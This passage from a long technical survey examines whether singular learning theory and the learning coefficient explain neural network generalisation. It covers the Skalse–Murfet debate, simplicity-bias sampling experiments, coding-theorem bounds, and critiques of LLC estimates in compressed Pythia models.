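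Daniel Murfet largely accepts this narrower form in the discussion below *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, and separates two puzzles. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, when the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) would penalise it so heavily. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to solving this, subject to questions about finite data and SGD. The second is why neural networks, out of all such models, generalise well on real data. Murfet says the theory does not solve this, and that a solution needs some ingredient specific to neural networks. Skalse replies that this is exactly the criticism.

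Murfet does claim that the theory makes the second puzzle more precise. If we draw one parameter from the posterior, its expected loss on new data is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the loss of the best solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log probabilities of the training examples vary across the posterior. The question then becomes why networks have low values of L₀, λ and ν on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduction is relevant and non-trivial, but considered the parameter-function map a more direct route to an answer.

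They also disagreed about what defenders had claimed. One introductory post equated complex singularities with fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalisation. Murfet defended this as correct in context, and argued that networks obey Occam's razor in the sense that their free energy includes a penalty for complexity. Skalse asked whether the polynomial model would then obey Occam's razor too, which it would, because the formula applies to both. Murfet conceded that readers could easily take such posts to claim more, and reported meeting people who believed the theory had solved the second puzzle.

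Skalse conceded in turn that the polynomial example is pathological and that a low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks. The two sides disagree about what the mathematics proves, but their positions are close.

Another commenter attributed the pathology to symmetries, arguing that every parameter in the polynomial model has the same ones, whereas a neural network has extra freedom at particular weights. In a ReLU network with one input, each hidden unit puts a kink in a piecewise linear function. If the pieces on either side line up, the kink vanishes and its position can change without changing the function, so functions with fewer visible kinks have more degeneracy. This is a plausible reason for λ to track simplicity in real networks. The commenter's description of the polynomial model isn't quite right, though, because the solutions of θ₂θ₃ = c form a smooth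 curve when c is nonzero and a cross when c is zero, and this change produces the differences in the table.

### A parameter's coefficient and a function's complexity

Skalse calls it a type error to say that a function has a low λ, because the value depends on the architecture. Even within one architecture, the value can vary: the zero function in the earlier model w₁w₂²x has an LLC of 1/2 at one parameter and 1/4 at another. This matters little for a Bayesian learner, because Lin shows that the coefficient for the whole parameter space is the smallest of the local ones, so the most degenerate way of computing the true function determines the penalty. SGD may stop at a different parameter, so an LLC measured on a trained network describes the implementation that training reached, and the same function may have a much more degenerate one.

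Defenders answer that Kolmogorov complexity is also relative, since it depends on the choice of universal machine. The comparison is only partly fair, because changing the machine shifts every program length by at most a fixed number of bits, however much data arrives, while changing the map changes λ, which multiplies log n. In the example with k = 5, the new coordinate saves 5.5 nats at a million examples and 11 at a trillion. One commenter conjectured that the coefficients of two model classes might still obey some analogue of the invariance theorem. Skalse pointed out that a loose version holds trivially, because λ has a minimum and a maximum in each class. A version that preserved the ranking of functions would be false, because one of the two orderings of w^k favours the slope zero and the other favours s.

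### Objections about finite data and ReLU units

In a post, Skalse also questions whether the most singular points matter in practice. For a loss of min(|w₁|, |w₂|), the solutions form the same cross as for w₁²w₂², but the low-loss region is not concentrated near the centre. Within the square from −1 to 1, about 10% of that region has both coordinates within 0.1 of zero at any small tolerance. For w₁²w₂², the share is 42% at a tolerance of one millionth and tends to 100% as the tolerance shrinks. The difference arises because the first loss is not analytic, and the losses of ReLU networks need not be analytic either. Some defenders regard modelling SGD as Bayesian learning as the larger problem, but Skalse doesn't object to it.

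A newer post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, argues that λ can be irrelevant even when every assumption holds. It considers a network with one input, 128 hidden tanh units and no biases, trained to output zero. The post gives the exact coefficient as 64. It expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, a standard set of independent components for Gaussian inputs. The higher components are too small to detect with a realistic amount of data, so the effective number of constraints is small. The post concludes that an estimate of λ would reach 64 only with an astronomically large data set.

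The mechanism is sound, but 64 is only a loose upper bound on the coefficient, obtained by setting all 128 outgoing weights to zero. The output is a sum of odd powers of x. If every incoming weight is smaller than ε^(1/46), the terms from x²³ onwards are negligible, and eleven linear conditions on the outgoing weights suffice to make the remaining terms small. Multiplying the volumes for the incoming and outgoing weights gives λ ≤ (128 + 11² + 11)/46, or about 5.7. The post's estimate of how much data the theory needs is therefore invalid, because it assumes a final value of 64. The post also warns more broadly that, at a finite n, the widths of the low-loss region can matter as much as the exponent, and this warning does not depend on the value of 64.

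### The charge of circularity

If a function counts as simple for a network when it takes up a large share of the network's possible weight settings, then "networks prefer what is simple for networks" is true by definition. The same claim is equally true of Skalse's polynomial model, whose implied code uses four fewer bits for x⁴ than for the constant 1.

Sterkenburg shows how far such redescription can go. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and limits on its running time so that the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. One does this by building a machine that emulates only that method within the limits. The claim that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction is therefore empty unless the machine is chosen on independent grounds. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity matters to the guarantee in Solomonoff's own theory, which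 is that the predictor's total loss exceeds that of any rival in its mixture by at most −log of that rival's weight. This holds whatever the reason for the weight. Sterkenburg accepts that experiments can reveal a network's bias towards functions that a particular compression program shortens, but treats this as the start of an explanation, with the next step being to ask which kinds of data that bias suits.

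Zach Furman, who is sympathetic to singular learning theory, gives a similar warning in comments on the hypothesis that deep learning searches for programs. Furman believes that the parameter-function map strongly favours simple functions, for reasons connected with the theory. But inferring "learning has a simplicity bias" from "learning favours a low LLC" is circular if simplicity is defined by the LLC. Furman adds that good performance on real tasks requires both a learner that favours simple solutions and tasks that have them. The second condition is a fact about the world, so it needs a notion of simplicity that doesn't depend on the model, such as Kolmogorov complexity.

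An argument from the discussion of Skalse's post is less circular. If a network with three hidden units generates the data and the learner has four, the spare unit creates extra degeneracy and lowers λ. Skalse asked whether this assumes that the network's bias matches the world. It does assume that small networks describe the world well, but the number of units a function needs is defined without reference to λ or volume. The claim that wide networks favour functions that narrower networks can compute could therefore have been false. A sceptic can still object that width is a measure of complexity specific to neural networks.

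### The missing premise

Half of the link to program length is easy to prove, namely that a function filling a large share of parameter space has a short program. At most 1,000 non-overlapping regions can each fill a thousandth of parameter space, so a program can specify any of them with a description of the architecture and a number from 1 to 1,000. In general, if the architecture and the prior take B bits to describe, a function that fills a share 2^(−s) of parameter space has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about B + s bits. For real-valued functions, the same holds up to the chosen tolerance. A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* used this argument, a version of Levin's coding theorem, to show that under any simple map from parameters to functions, very complex functions each fill only a small share of parameter space.

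It also limits the counterexamples. The model s + w^k can give a large volume to a slope s with 100 random digits only if it contains those digits, so B grows with the number of digits. Skalse's polynomials avoid this increase because x⁴ and 1 both have very short programs, whose lengths differ by a few bits at most. Skalse acknowledges relying on an informal sense that one is a less plausible guess than the other.

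The coding argument applies to polynomials as much as to networks, and it allows a simple function to have a tiny volume. What it leaves out is a bound in the other direction. For an architecture with its usual distribution of weights, the premise would be that every function f of practical interest satisfies

−log₂(share of weights that compute f) ≤ a·C(f) + b,

where C(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, a is not much larger than one, and b is modest. Together with the coding argument, this implies that f has a larger volume than any rival g that fits the data equally well and has C(g) > a·C(f) + b + B. If a = 2 and b + B = 10,000 bits, a 5,000-bit function beats every rival above 20,000 bits. Between rivals that are closer in complexity, the volumes could still go either way.

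Skalse regards premises of this kind as probably true, and argues that singular learning theory is unnecessary once we accept them. For functions this is largely right, because the inequality involves volumes and not λ. The theory is more useful for studying implementations, since researchers can estimate the LLC at a trained network's weights, and two networks that compute the same function can have different LLCs. To derive a preference for simple algorithms, we would need a similar premise about the share of weights that implement each algorithm. That premise is harder to state without an agreed definition of an algorithm for continuous weights, and error correction can give the longer of two programs the lower λ. Researchers can at least test the premise about functions in small networks, by drawing weights at random and counting how often they compute each function.

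## Sampling experiments: which functions random parameters compute

If the missing premise is true, random weights should often compute functions with short programs. Valle Pérez and colleagues ran the original experiment on their seven-input network, which has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They drew up to ten billion weight settings, recorded the network's outputs on all 128 inputs as a 128-bit string for each one, and counted how often each string appeared. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect on the overall pattern.

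The frequencies closely follow Zipf's law. The function with rank r has a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, so the most common function appears in about 1% of draws. A function must have a probability of at least 10^(−10) to appear once on average, so the counts cover about eight orders of magnitude. Valle Pérez and colleagues also give a range of 39 orders, which they get by extending the law to all 2^128 functions. If the law does extend that far, the functions common enough to expect in the sample fill only about a fifth of parameter space, and rarer functions fill the rest.

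To measure complexity, the group used the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not appeared before. A repetitive string has few words. The complexity of a 128-bit string is seven times the average number of words in the string and its reverse. The two constant strings are exceptions, with a complexity of 7. In a sample of 100 million parameter settings, every high-probability function had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and with two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input.

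### The coding-theorem bound

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives an upper limit on these probabilities that applies far beyond neural networks. It uses the coding argument from the debate over Skalse's polynomials. A program can tabulate P(f) by going through every weight setting at some finite precision, and the table can be used to give f a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits. If the rest of the description of f takes B bits, then P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+B), where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The program would take far too long to run in practice, but the bound still holds because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time.

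Since nobody can compute K(f), Dingle and colleagues replace it with a stand-in K̃(f), such as the Lempel-Ziv measure, and allow for a different slope:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f)+b).

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. Dingle and colleagues assume this form and then test it. They estimate a as the logarithm of the number of possible outputs divided by the largest complexity among those outputs, and set b to about zero when they have no data to fit it. With a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about a thousand.

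The limit fits several unrelated systems well, including the folding of RNA molecules and a model of financial trading. Two maps built from 32 × 32 matrices show why B must be small. In both, more than half of the inputs map to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but only the map whose matrix has a short description favours simple outputs. A random matrix takes many bits to write down, so the limit hardly constrains the outputs of a map built from one. A network architecture has a short description, even when the trained weights do not.

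### Simple functions can still be rare

The bound allows simple functions to have tiny shares of parameter space, but together such functions can't fill much of it. All functions whose probability is at least Δ bits below 2^(−K(f)) have a combined probability of at most 2^(−Δ) times the sum of 2^(−K(f)), which is at most one by Kraft's inequality. Functions ten or more bits below 2^(−K(f)) therefore fill less than 0.1% of parameter space. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) derives a limit of this kind and describes the simple but rare outputs as patterns that the map is bad at generating. The result explains why random draws mostly land near the bound, but it doesn't guarantee a large share for any particular simple function. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022)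 treats this as a weakness of the bound as a predictor.

Using Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity adds further errors. Suppose one function copies the first of the seven inputs and another copies the fourth. If the weights are independent and follow the same distribution for every input, the two functions have exactly the same share, because swapping the inputs turns one into the other. But their Lempel-Ziv complexities are 21 and 28, so with a = 1 the limits on their shares differ by a factor of 128. The complexities differ because the measure depends on the order in which the experimenter lists the inputs, which has no effect on the shares. Lempel-Ziv complexity is also high for pseudorandom strings with short programs, such as the digits of π.

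Sterkenburg accepts that such experiments can reveal a bias towards compressible functions, but writes that treating this prior as a proxy for Solomonoff's "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful".

### A proof for a single layer

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves part of the bias for the simplest network, a perceptron, which is a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If the unit has no bias term and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the number of the 128 possible input strings that it maps to 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 127.

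To see why, fix the sizes of the seven weights and vary only their signs. Let B be the set of inputs with negative weights. For any set of inputs that are switched on, form a new set by removing the inputs that are in B and adding the inputs in B that were switched off. The weighted sum equals the total weight size of the new set minus that of B. The answer is 1 exactly when the new set is heavier than B, so the number of 1s is the number of sets heavier than B. As the signs vary, B runs through all 128 possible sets once, and each count from 0 to 127 occurs once.

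A function picked uniformly from all 2^128 has between 53 and 75 ones about 96% of the time. For a perceptron with random parameters, the figure is 18%, so lopsided functions are far more common. Adding ReLU layers strengthens this bias towards lopsided functions. Lopsidedness accounts for only part of the simplicity bias, because the string 0101… is simple even though it has equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Among functions with 64 ones, simple strings like this one have the highest probabilities.

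### How strong the bias has to be

ReLU networks make it hard to tell whether this bias causes good generalisation, because changing their initial weights barely alters the bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, instead used networks with ten layers of tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped response. As the standard deviation σ_w of the initial weights increases, the simplicity bias of these networks weakens and they pass from an ordered regime, in which nearby inputs become more alike from layer to layer, to a chaotic one, in which nearby inputs move apart.

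At σ_w = 8 the bias is weaker, but Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions still have about 10^25 times the average probability. Even so, a random network almost always computes a complex function, because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability of 2^(−K), as in the padding argument for programs, every level of complexity is equally likely in total. If each has a probability of 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20. The measured distribution over complexity is nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and leans heavily towards complex functions at σ_w = 8.

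The group then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The σ_w = 1 network made far fewer errors on simple target functions, but both networks did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picks uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data does no better than chance on any target.

The size of the initial weights also affects how training proceeds, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the prior. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the outcome of training from the prior. If a function f gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε(f) of inputs, it fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε(f))^m. Averaged over training sets, Bayes' rule becomes approximately

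P(f | data) ∝ P(f) · (1 − ε(f))^m.

A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting all 64 examples. There are too many functions to apply the formula to each one, so the group sorted them by complexity. For each complexity level, they multiplied the total prior probability by the average chance of fitting for the five most accurate functions they had found at that level. The predictions captured the main trends in 1,000 trained networks for three targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ_w. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

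This is good evidence that, in this small system, the prior determines how complex the learned function will be. It doesn't show that training picks individual functions in proportion to their share. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested that more directly by training on 118 of the 128 inputs, which leaves only 1,024 functions that fit. Training found functions about as often as an approximate Bayesian calculation predicted, with some scatter, but the match was much worse when they assumed a smaller variance for the weights. Both groups used a variant of SGD that concentrates on misclassified examples, because ordinary SGD often failed to fit the training data.

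On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, tanh networks also generalised worse as σ_w and depth increased. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the posterior for these larger systems, so the evidence there is only that the trends resemble those in the smaller system.

### Frequency and the length of a logical formula

A formula in disjunctive normal form is a list of clauses joined by "or", in which each clause joins inputs or their negations by "and". The formula "(x₁ and not x₂) or x₃" has two clauses and a length of three. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-layer network whose weight settings correspond one-to-one to such formulas, apart from reorderings of the hidden units. Each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1, each hidden unit computes one clause, and the output unit joins the results by "or" and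 can negate the whole formula. The number of nonzero first-layer weights equals the formula's length, so the shortest formula for a function gives the smallest possible weight norm in that layer.

Mingard (2025), in the thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, proves how the share P(f) scales with the number of inputs for three families: constant functions, functions with a fixed number of 1s, and parity functions, which indicate whether an odd number of the first k inputs are on. Within the second and third families, functions whose shortest formulas are longer have smaller shares, but this ordering fails across families. The table gives shares for networks with seven inputs and 128 hidden units, the size Mingard trained.

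| Function | Length of shortest formula | Share of weight settings |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 or always 1 (together) | 0 | at least 93% |
| 1 on exactly one of the 128 inputs | 7 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Copy of the first input | 1 | about 1 in 10^61 |
| Parity of all seven inputs | 448 | less than 1 in 10^195 |

For the network to copy its first input, every active hidden unit must include that input in its clause with the right sign. Each unit has about a one in three chance of doing this, and all 128 must do it. For the network to compute parity, every active unit must check all seven inputs and match one of 64 correct patterns, which has a chance of about 3% per unit.

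The premise therefore fails in this network, since copying an input and computing parity both have very short programs. Much of the failure comes from the network's design, which gives any hidden unit with a nonzero incoming weight full influence on the output. In an ordinary network, a unit can have a small outgoing weight or a bias that switches it off. The theorem proves that simple functions can be rare, but the size of the effect may differ in ordinary networks.

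Weight decay strengthens the preference for short formulas. If the sampler penalises each nonzero weight by γ, it multiplies the posterior weight of a function by about e^(−γL), where L is the length of its shortest formula. The approximation assumes that the setting with the fewest nonzero weights dominates the total for each function, which requires a strong penalty. In Mingard's experiments, a sampler with weight decay found the exact eight-clause formula for the parity of four inputs, and test accuracy improved for the parity of up to four inputs. The sampler did not learn the parity of six or seven inputs. For seven inputs, more training data lowered test accuracy, probably because flipping any one input changes the parity, so a learner that gives neighbouring inputs the same answer is usually wrong.

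Musat's theorem for looped transformers relates the smallest weight norm to program length, but in this network that norm corresponds to formula length. The two lengths are very different for parity, which needs a formula with 448 literals but can be computed by a program with a short loop.

### Architectures without a simplicity bias

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues drew random weights for many architectures and evaluated each network on a grid of inputs. They measured each function's complexity by the frequencies of its component waves, the order of its component polynomials, and Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

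Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or the weights larger. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity even with ReLU units. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every type of unit, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, removed the effect of weight scale. Network width did not affect complexity. Random transformers also produced sequences of low complexity, though the choice of components could change how complex the sequences were.

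Teney and colleagues also built a network from sine waves with all frequencies equally likely. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is practically useless on new data. The simplicity bias therefore comes from particular components, and engineers can weaken it, remove it or make it favour complex functions.

They also report that a bias towards complexity can help a network learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A short program can compute modular addition, but the output changes abruptly from one input to the next, so the function counts as complex when measured by frequency. A preference for smooth functions is therefore different from a preference for short programs, even though the two favour the same functions on many everyday tasks.

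### Random draws and gradient training

If volume explains generalisation, weights drawn at random until they fit the training data should predict new data about as well as trained weights do. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe conflicting results in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until the network fit up to 32 examples in two classes, and these networks generalised worse than ones trained with SGD. A separate group used methods from molecular dynamics on larger training sets and found that, in many cases, typical weights with a low training loss generalised at least as well as weights trained with SGD.

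Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. Drawing random weights until they fit 300 images in ten classes is impractical, so they estimated the volumes with the Wang–Landau algorithm. It takes a random walk through the weights, and the more often it has visited a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it is to return there. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally, the accumulated adjustments to these probabilities give the combinations' relative volumes. The group applied this method to three networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, on two image data sets with 30, 300 or 600 training examples.

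The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. The training method adds a useful bias of its own when there is little data, and the architecture accounts for more of the result with more data. The experiments used networks with binary weights and at most 600 training images, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues at ordinary scales.

### A finite volume and a volume exponent

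Both P(f) and λ describe the volume of good parameters. If we plot −log V(ε) against log(1/ε), λ is the slope of the curve at very small tolerances, while −log P(f) is a single height on the curve. The constant c in the volume law shifts the curve up or down without changing its slope.

For Boolean functions we can state the relation exactly. Let the error of a weight setting be the fraction of the 128 inputs on which its answer differs from f. No setting has an error strictly between 0 and 1/128, so V(ε) = P(f) for every ε below 1/128. The exponent is then zero for every function with a positive share, and c equals P(f). Under this measure of error, λ can't distinguish any two such functions, and the constant that asymptotic theory leaves out contains all the information. (The error jumps from one value to the next, so Watanabe's theorems don't apply to it.)

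To get an informative learning coefficient λ, we need a smooth loss and a real-valued target, such as a probability of 0.9 for one answer and 0.1 for the other. Many such targets round to the same Boolean function, and they can have different values of λ.

Even with a smooth loss, the two quantities can rank solutions differently. Suppose a single parameter w ranges from −1 to 1, and the loss is 10,000w⁴ near solution A and w² near solution B. Then λ is 1/4 for A and 1/2 for B.

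| Tolerance ε | Share of the range near A | Share of the range near B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.2% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.00000001 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

At a tolerance of 0.01, B has three times the volume of A despite its higher λ. If both solutions fit equally well, a Bayesian learner favours B up to about 9,000 examples and A after that.

With more parameters, the crossover can require an unrealistic number of examples. Let solution A constrain ten parameters, with loss 10,000(w₁² + … + w₁₀²), and let B constrain twelve, with loss w₁² + … + w₁₂². Then λ is 5 for A and 6 for B, but B has the larger volume at every tolerance above about 8 × 10^(−20). The learner would need about 8 × 10^19 examples before it favored A, the solution with the lower λ.

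P(f) also covers every parameter setting that computes f, whereas the local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the neighbourhood of a single setting. In the network with two hidden layers of 40 units, a solution in which all the units differ has (40!)², or about 2^318, copies that differ only in the order of the units. These copies all add to P(f) without affecting the LLC.

None of these sampling experiments estimates the learning coefficient λ for the functions it counts, so they don't show whether common functions have low λ. A direct test could take functions with well-measured shares in the seven-input network, give each one the same pair of target probabilities, and estimate λ at the solutions. It would also need to measure volumes at several tolerances, because agreement at one tolerance could come from the constants alone.

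## Measurements on trained networks: compressibility against the learning coefficient

Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a large network by starting from its trained weights and measuring how the loss responds when they change them, because they can't find such a network by drawing weights at random. To test whether networks with a higher LLC tolerate less compression, they can also compress each network until its loss rises by a set amount.

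### Estimating the coefficient

The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced draws many networks w near the trained network w\*, with probability proportional to

exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖² ),

and computes

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) over the draws − Lₙ(w\*)),

where Lₙ is the training loss. The first term in the exponent favours a low loss and the second keeps the draws close to w\*. If the volume law holds in the region the draws cover, their loss averages λ/(nβ) above the minimum, so multiplying by nβ recovers λ. The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step. The result depends on the inverse temperature nβ, the localization strength γ, the step size, the number of steps and the noise from using small batches.

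Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity, are the main large models with a known λ. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Samplers that adapt the step size to each weight gave the best estimates of λ. The exact value is usually unknown for nonlinear networks, so researchers check indirectly whether the estimates behave as a measure of complexity should, for example by comparing them with how compressible the networks are.

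### Rounding the weights of Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues compared compressibility with the learning coefficient in Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs appeared unstable.

To compress a checkpoint, they chose a range from −m to m, moved any weight outside the range to its nearest end, and rounded every weight to a grid of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values. For each n_q, they searched for the m that gave the lowest loss after rounding. The critical n_q is the smallest one that keeps the rise in loss within 0.5 nats per token, roughly where the curves of loss against n_q bend sharply. A higher critical n_q means the network is less compressible.

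The local learning coefficient (LLC) estimates used nβ = 30, γ = 300 and four sampling chains of 100 or 200 steps. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a high-end GPU.

Within each model, the critical n_q rose with the estimated LLC. Linear fits had R² of at least 0.98, but they cover only selected ranges of checkpoints. The last checkpoints of the 14M and 70M models are missing from the data because the rounding procedure failed on them. Other loss tolerances gave curves of a similar shape. When the group set m to the largest weight instead of optimising it, the critical n_q still rose with the LLC, but the linear fits were worse.

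Other ways of damaging the networks gave weaker results.

| Method | What Urdshals and colleagues varied | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Factorization | Share of parameters left after replacing weight matrices with low-rank products | Less compressible at a higher LLC in most models, but the 6.9B model flattens late in training |
| Relative noise | Size of random noise proportional to each weight | Tolerable noise mostly falls as the LLC rises |
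| Absolute noise | Size of random noise equal for all weights | No consistent pattern |
| Pruning | Share of attention heads kept, followed by 1,000 steps of retraining | Curves too irregular to define a critical share |

The sharp bend in the 6.9B model's factorization curves moves to a loss rise of 1 to 1.5 nats late in training, so 0.5 may be the wrong tolerance to use. Urdshals and colleagues attribute the pattern for absolute noise to changes in the size of the weights during training. These changes also matter for the LLC, because the estimator's localization term measures distance in absolute units too.

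### Levels or bits

The formula from the two-part code predicts that the number of bits per weight, log₂ n_q, rises linearly with λ, so n_q itself should rise exponentially. Urdshals and colleagues present their linear fit as the formula's prediction, but they plot and fit n_q rather than log₂ n_q.

A good linear fit is not enough to determine which relation holds. If n_q grows exactly exponentially and triples across a set of evenly spaced points, a straight line fitted to them still has an R² of 0.98. The data may therefore be consistent with the predicted shape, but they don't rule out others.

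A bigger problem is that, with a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives fewer bits per weight than even the coarsest grid in these experiments uses. At this tolerance log₂(1/ε) equals one, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight, where d is the number of weights. That is less than one bit whenever λ is below d, and at most half a bit if the truth is realizable. The coarsest grid has three values, −m, 0 and m, and takes 1.6 bits per weight. For an LLC of 500 in the 6.9B model, the formula gives 0.00000007 bits per weight.

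The predicted slope fails in the same way. To double n_q at this tolerance, λ would have to rise by d, which is 14 million even for the smallest model, while the estimates of λ are in the hundreds. The formula describes the limit of small ε, and at 0.5 nats the constants it omits are far larger than the term it keeps. The experiment supports a correlation between two measures of fragility, but the theory doesn't explain the line's slope.

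### Explanations that do not involve degeneracy

Ordinary curvature could produce a similar correlation. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvatures μ₁, μ₂, … and no flat directions, so that the true λ is d/2 however sharp the bowl is. The estimator then gives

λ̂ = ½ × [ nβμ₁/(nβμ₁ + γ) + nβμ₂/(nβμ₂ + γ) + … ].

With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction needs a curvature of at least 10 to contribute 1/4 to the estimate, which is half its correct value of 1/2. If most curvatures are well below 10, the estimate is about 0.05 times their sum. Rounding with a spacing of h raises the loss by about h²/24 times the same sum. Training that increased the curvatures would therefore raise both the estimated LLC and the critical n_q, even though the true λ stayed at d/2.

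In this case n_q grows like the square root of the estimate. Over a fourfold range of the estimate, a straight line fits that square root with an R² of 0.99, so the reported fits can't rule out this explanation either.

Training time is another possible common cause. The estimated LLC rises smoothly with the training step in every Pythia model except the three smallest. The critical n_q also rises with the training step, and Urdshals and colleagues note that its curves against the step look much like its curves against the LLC. Any two quantities that grow steadily during training would look related when plotted against each other. Separating the effect of complexity from that of training time would require networks with equal training but different complexity, or a stretch of training in which complexity falls.

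Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show how much a shared trend can contribute to a correlation. They followed 144 components of Pythia-1B through all 154 released checkpoints on a bracket-matching task. For each component they measured the total curvature of the loss and the effect of switching the component off. The median rank correlation between the two over training was 0.59, but it fell to 0.15 after they adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. Changes between neighbouring checkpoints still correlated at 0.51 after the same adjustment, though much of that correlation came from changes common to the whole model. The compression study measured different quantities and made no comparable adjustment.

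### How far the sampler moves

The LLC describes parameters very close to the trained network, but SGLD, the sampler used to estimate it, can end up far away. Ji and colleagues found that under standard settings SGLD moves each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions. When they made the localization strong enough to preserve the predictions, only the localization term, and not the loss, influenced where the sampler went.

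The settings in the compression study suggest the same problem. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' average loss is 3.3 nats per token higher than the trained network's. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. If the trained network has a loss of 2.5, any estimate above about 250 implies that the sampled networks do worse on average than uniform guessing. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates "on the order of hundreds", so the networks they sampled perform much worse than the trained one.

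This could also help explain why the estimate rises during training. If the sampled networks end up at roughly the same poor loss at every checkpoint, the estimate rises by 30 for each nat by which training lowers the real network's loss. The LLC would then provide little information beyond the training loss. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the Pythia curves, but a plot of the sampled networks' losses would show whether it does.

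Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator has weaknesses. Convergence theorems for SGLD assume conditions that some neural networks do not meet. Theory justifies β = 1/log n, but the group found this setting too unstable and used nβ = 30, the value the rule would give for about 150 examples. Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet have proved that temperature sets the sampler's resolution, so a warmer sampler detects only the coarser features of the loss. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare checkpoints of the same model under fixed settings, hoping that any bias affects them all alike. Comparisons between models are harder to justify, because the step size falls from 0.001 for the 14M model to 0.000003 for the 6.9B model.

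Researchers also choose very different settings for different tasks. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses step sizes that differ by up to a factor of 300 between experiments, and sets γ to 1 or 5 instead of 300, because the estimates needed tuning to be numerically stable.

### No plateau in the count

If the network has a well-defined λ at the scale of the measurement, the estimate should level off as nβ increases. Ji and colleagues tested this without SGLD. They defined a region in which the model's predictions barely change, with a divergence of at most 0.02 nats, and perturbed one component at a time within it. The loss there was almost exactly quadratic, so they could compute the curvatures and use the formula above at any temperature, with weights measured in units of their typical size.

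The LLC estimate kept growing, increasing about fifteenfold as nβ/γ rose from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The estimate counts the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold. This threshold falls as nβ rises, and because the curvatures are spread over a continuous range, more directions keep passing it. An LLC figure for these components therefore means little unless it is reported with the scale at which it was measured.

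Ji and colleagues also examined what the estimate captures beyond curvature. Within the region where the model's predictions are preserved, the next term after curvature in the expansion of the loss contributed a median of 0.03% of the estimate at nβ/γ = 10,000. Standard SGLD estimates, whose samples leave this region, included higher-order effects, but these followed a trend common to the whole model and did not identify which components mattered for the task.

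A more careful sampler that changed one component at a time did better at the final checkpoint. Its ranking of the 144 components had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of switching them off. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The study covers one model and essentially one synthetic task, so other models or tasks may show a plateau.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

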